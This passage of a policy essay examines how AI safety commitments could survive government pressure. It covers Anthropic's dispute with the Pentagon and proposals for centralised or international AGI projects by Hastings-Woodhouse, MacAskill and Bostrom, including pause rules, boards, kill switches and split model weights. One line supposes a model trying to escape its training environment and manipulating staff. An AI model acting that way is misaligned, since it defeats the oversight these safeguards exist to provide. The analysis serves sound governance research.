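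Much of the government's case depends on Anthropic being one supplier among several, which makes a refusal an inconvenience that the state can tolerate. A single AI programme would have no replacement, so a refusal by its managers really would be a veto over the armed forces. A government would then have a much better argument for taking that power away from them, and would probably do so.

### What rivals accepted

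By the time of the ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic. Google followed in April with the contract that gave it no veto.

OpenAI claimed a different kind of protection, a "safety layer" that it and the department had agreed on. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which the news site The Information published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused the two sides of telling "straight up lies". He had just lost a large customer to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his opinion. Still, a safeguard that the supplier operates has the advantage over a contract clause that it can work without anyone suing. But after the September ruling, a technical safeguard that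 stopped the military from doing something lawful could count as manipulation, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

The rivals' willingness to sign weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, since Hegseth could point to it when he set his deadline. But it may also have protected the company, because a department that can buy a similar model elsewhere has less reason to seize the one it wants or compel its developer to supply it.

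Some of the rivals' employees supported Anthropic. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, in a personal capacity, supporting a competitor against a customer their employers wanted to keep. Staff in a single state programme would probably have neither a competitor to support nor permission to file such a brief.

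### The price of refusing

Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military.

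These were serious losses, but the company survived them easily. It raised a reported $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. Anthropic could keep to its principles because most of its customers were outside the military. The courts also helped. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would have forced many other companies to choose between Anthropic and the military, but Lin blocked it within a month.

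The two limits therefore survived as commitments, since Anthropic did not remove them and the department could not force it to. It is unclear whether anyone broke them, because the military kept using Claude during the phase-out, including to support operations against Iran, and Anthropic could not see how it was being used. The limits also apply only to Claude, so the department can try to use another developer's model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

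A nationalised company could not have held out as Anthropic did, because it would have had no other customers to fall back on and no right to walk away. The government would not need the Defense Production Act or a supply chain label, because the secretary could instruct the managers to delete the two limits and replace any who refused. Researchers could still resign, but the government would keep the model.

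Researchers on the government's payroll would also have less legal protection if they spoke out. Courts let the government restrict the speech of its employees, and sometimes its contractors, more than that of the general public, because an employer needs to get its work done. Lin found that this looser test did not apply to Anthropic, since Trump and Hegseth had used the power of the state against an outside company and gone far beyond ending a contract. She also found that Anthropic would have won even under the looser test. Government researchers would normally face that test, and they would have to meet it without a company's lawyers.

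## Designs for a single AI programme that would keep safety commitments

A state programme could not refuse its own government as Anthropic refused the Department of War, so its safety commitments would need some other protection. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) tries to design that protection in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has taken direct control of all AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, though she does not say in her introduction who they were or how many she interviewed.

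The paper announces four priorities but lists only three. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to align powerful AI. It should keep open the option of abandoning the rush to AGI if the evidence suggests that nobody can build it safely. And it should plan from the start what the country would do with AGI.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse does not always name an enforcer, so the last column of the table follows from the powers she gives each body.

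| Feature | How it would work | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report dangerous capabilities, and dissenters get a hearing | The board and the auditors |
| Pause protocols | Any staff member can halt a training run | The board, which decides when work resumes |
| Board oversight | Experts approve or refuse large training runs and new internal uses of models | The board, under an act of Congress |
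| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Possibly a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rivals' progress and plan for crises | Nobody outside the executive branch |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | Other countries, if they signed one |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how far AI systems may speed up its research | The board |

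Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would also report each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI used a multiple of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these rules would trigger six reviews at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

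Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders at the same time, through a system like the one American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel of three, as staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Ideally, the panel would come from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal. This process suits a dispute about a test better than an objection to policy like Szilard's. It is unclear whether whistleblower law covers people who use such channels. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to settle that and to protect anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief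 that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

The pause rules resemble Toyota's, which let any worker stop the production line. A junior researcher who saw a model trying to escape its training environment could get the run halted by going to a single senior colleague on duty. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the rule, but thinks a time limit on unapproved pauses would reduce the danger.

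The project would also stop at four checkpoints: before a model's main training, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before they gave it more access or computing power. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the Navy's reactor engineers do. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause and should accept the delay.

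The other features are less developed. The geopolitics division would be separate from the teams building AGI, which would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress. The verification project could be housed in a national laboratory with looser security, so that foreign engineers could help design chips that block forbidden computations. The research plan would cap how much AI systems could speed up the work, because if they made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

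### What a president could still undo

Under this design the president could order a halt at any time, but only the board could approve a restart after a safety pause. Congress would give the board its powers by statute, so a president could not lawfully abolish them by order. That partly answers Davidson and Hadshar's objection that a monopoly's safeguards are only policy.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is weaker on the board's membership. She would copy the appointment rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the safety board for the weapons plants, under which the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them. Those rules did not stop Trump from dismissing a commissioner in 2025 or prevent vacancies on the weapons board, and she does not discuss how to protect members from dismissal.

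Empty seats would at least be less of a problem for Hastings-Woodhouse's board than for the one that oversees the weapons plants. The plants keep running when their board lacks a quorum, but an AI project that needed its board's approval for each step would have to stop. A president who wanted to go ahead would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, perhaps with experts who thought the risks were small. Such experts would be easy to find, since AI researchers disagree widely about the risks. She warns that publishing on machine learning does not qualify someone to judge them, and many of the people who are qualified might already work for the project.

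She also does not say who could sue if the project ignored the board. In a classified programme, perhaps only the board's members would know that this had happened. The law would need to let them sue and brief Congress without the president's permission.

Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from the paper's scope, although it is the main objection to a single project. She does want a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the project, but the plan relies on emergency shutdowns or military intervention. The president commands the armed forces, so it would not help much if the president were behind the coup.

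### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Only one well-known promise by an AI company is about joining forces with a rival. In its Charter, which dates from April 2018 according to Willison (2026), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

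OpenAI would decide whether the other project had good values, took safety seriously and was ahead. The project could be a government's, since the Charter does not require it to be a company. The clause sets no conditions on what the other project does after receiving help. OpenAI could negotiate conditions, but Britain's experience after 1943 shows that it would have to do so before handing over its research.

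The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 in a weaker form. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that the corporation will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agrees only to "publish" the Charter, which it describes as setting out those principles.

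Critics of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee, regard the clause as readopted. But their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) points out that the clause does not legally bind the corporation because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. The previous commercial company's operating agreement had put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain noted during the negotiations.

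The California memorandum gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before OpenAI's non-profit parent agrees to a change in the corporation's mission or control, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. The memorandum does not require notice of changes to the Charter. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but the memorandum does not let it make OpenAI help a competitor.

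In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise to step aside, Euronews (2026) reported. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in August. Willison found that another term tied to AGI appeared to end that April. Under it, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

OpenAI's leaders now favour a different arrangement, a market in which many companies succeed and accept shared limits on how capable their systems become. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for this in a blog post around the start of December, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not anyone stopping (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic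 And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the clause, but it would be unwise to plan a merger around it.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill would give several governments a say in a single project. His plan, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Intelsat's members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system.

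The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite other countries to join, including China. Members would ban any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved it. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and divide its shares as follows:

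| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies, which buy in stages | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The project's safety policy would need a two-thirds majority, as would major decisions such as choosing the developer, releasing a model, amending the treaty or setting limits on the values that developers give the AI.

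MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would always need the support of at least five of its eight founding partners. His treaty text leaves this rule out. Without it, the United States might be able to rewrite the safety policy alone. If companies bought the 23%, or if it was still unsold and did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds.

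The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder one part, for example by secret sharing. In a simple version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country gets a different point on the line. Any two countries can draw the line and find the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Splitting protects weights in storage, but a data centre needs usable weights to run the model. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the split weights, and MacAskill concedes that the United States could plausibly reject the switches.

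An American president could probably also withdraw from the agreement. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, and MacAskill's draft has no rules on withdrawal. The partners' best protection would be their role in the chip supply. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and could stop selling them. Britain's uranium similarly gave it some influence in 1947, but not enough to keep its veto.

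MacAskill says the specifics of his plan are almost certainly wrong, and he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Forethought does not plan to pursue most of this work further, according to its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The series also includes a lighter proposal, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties, though enforcement of this proposal is also uncertain.

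### Companies with owners around the world

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AI in companies and letting people, funds and governments everywhere buy shares in the leading developers, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would still regulate safety and could stop a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

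Shares can be widely owned while a few holders control most of the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote, class B ten and class C a thousand, and founders might hold some of the class C shares. If one share in a thousand were class C and the rest class A, class C holders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom also wants votes to be widely spread, but his model does not guarantee it.

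He relies mainly on property law, which he thinks would be more robust than rules invented specially for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. He argues that this makes his model harder to expropriate than an Intelsat-style project owned only by governments. He adds that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from setting up a competing satellite system.

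The company could also put data centres and model weights abroad, and foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys. Each data centre would keep running only while enough of those governments sent it signed messages. Suppose nine countries hold keys and any six acting together should be able to stop the machines. The data centres would need at least four messages, because six refusals would leave only three. No country could stop the project alone, but the United States could not simply seize it and carry on.

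These barriers would protect a company's right to refuse but would not oblige it to be careful. The government could relax its safety rules by ordinary legislation, and shareholders might welcome that. In Bostrom's design, the keyholders act when someone violates their contractual rights, so a skipped safety test would not prompt them to act. He also lists the Defense Production Act among the government's existing powers, but not among those it would give up. Hegseth could therefore have made the same threat to a company with owners in a hundred countries. Those owners and their governments might have complained loudly, but an order to supply a model does not confiscate anyone's shares.

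Bostrom says that his model is very imperfect. He acknowledges that poor countries would have little influence, but calculates that a nationalised American project would be more unequal because it would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He does not choose between one company and several. With only one, the government might have to suppress or merge its competitors, and would lose the alternative suppliers that made Anthropic's refusal tolerable. He also doubts that regulation could keep up if AI improved very quickly, in which case the outcome would depend largely on the values and competence of the people in key positions.
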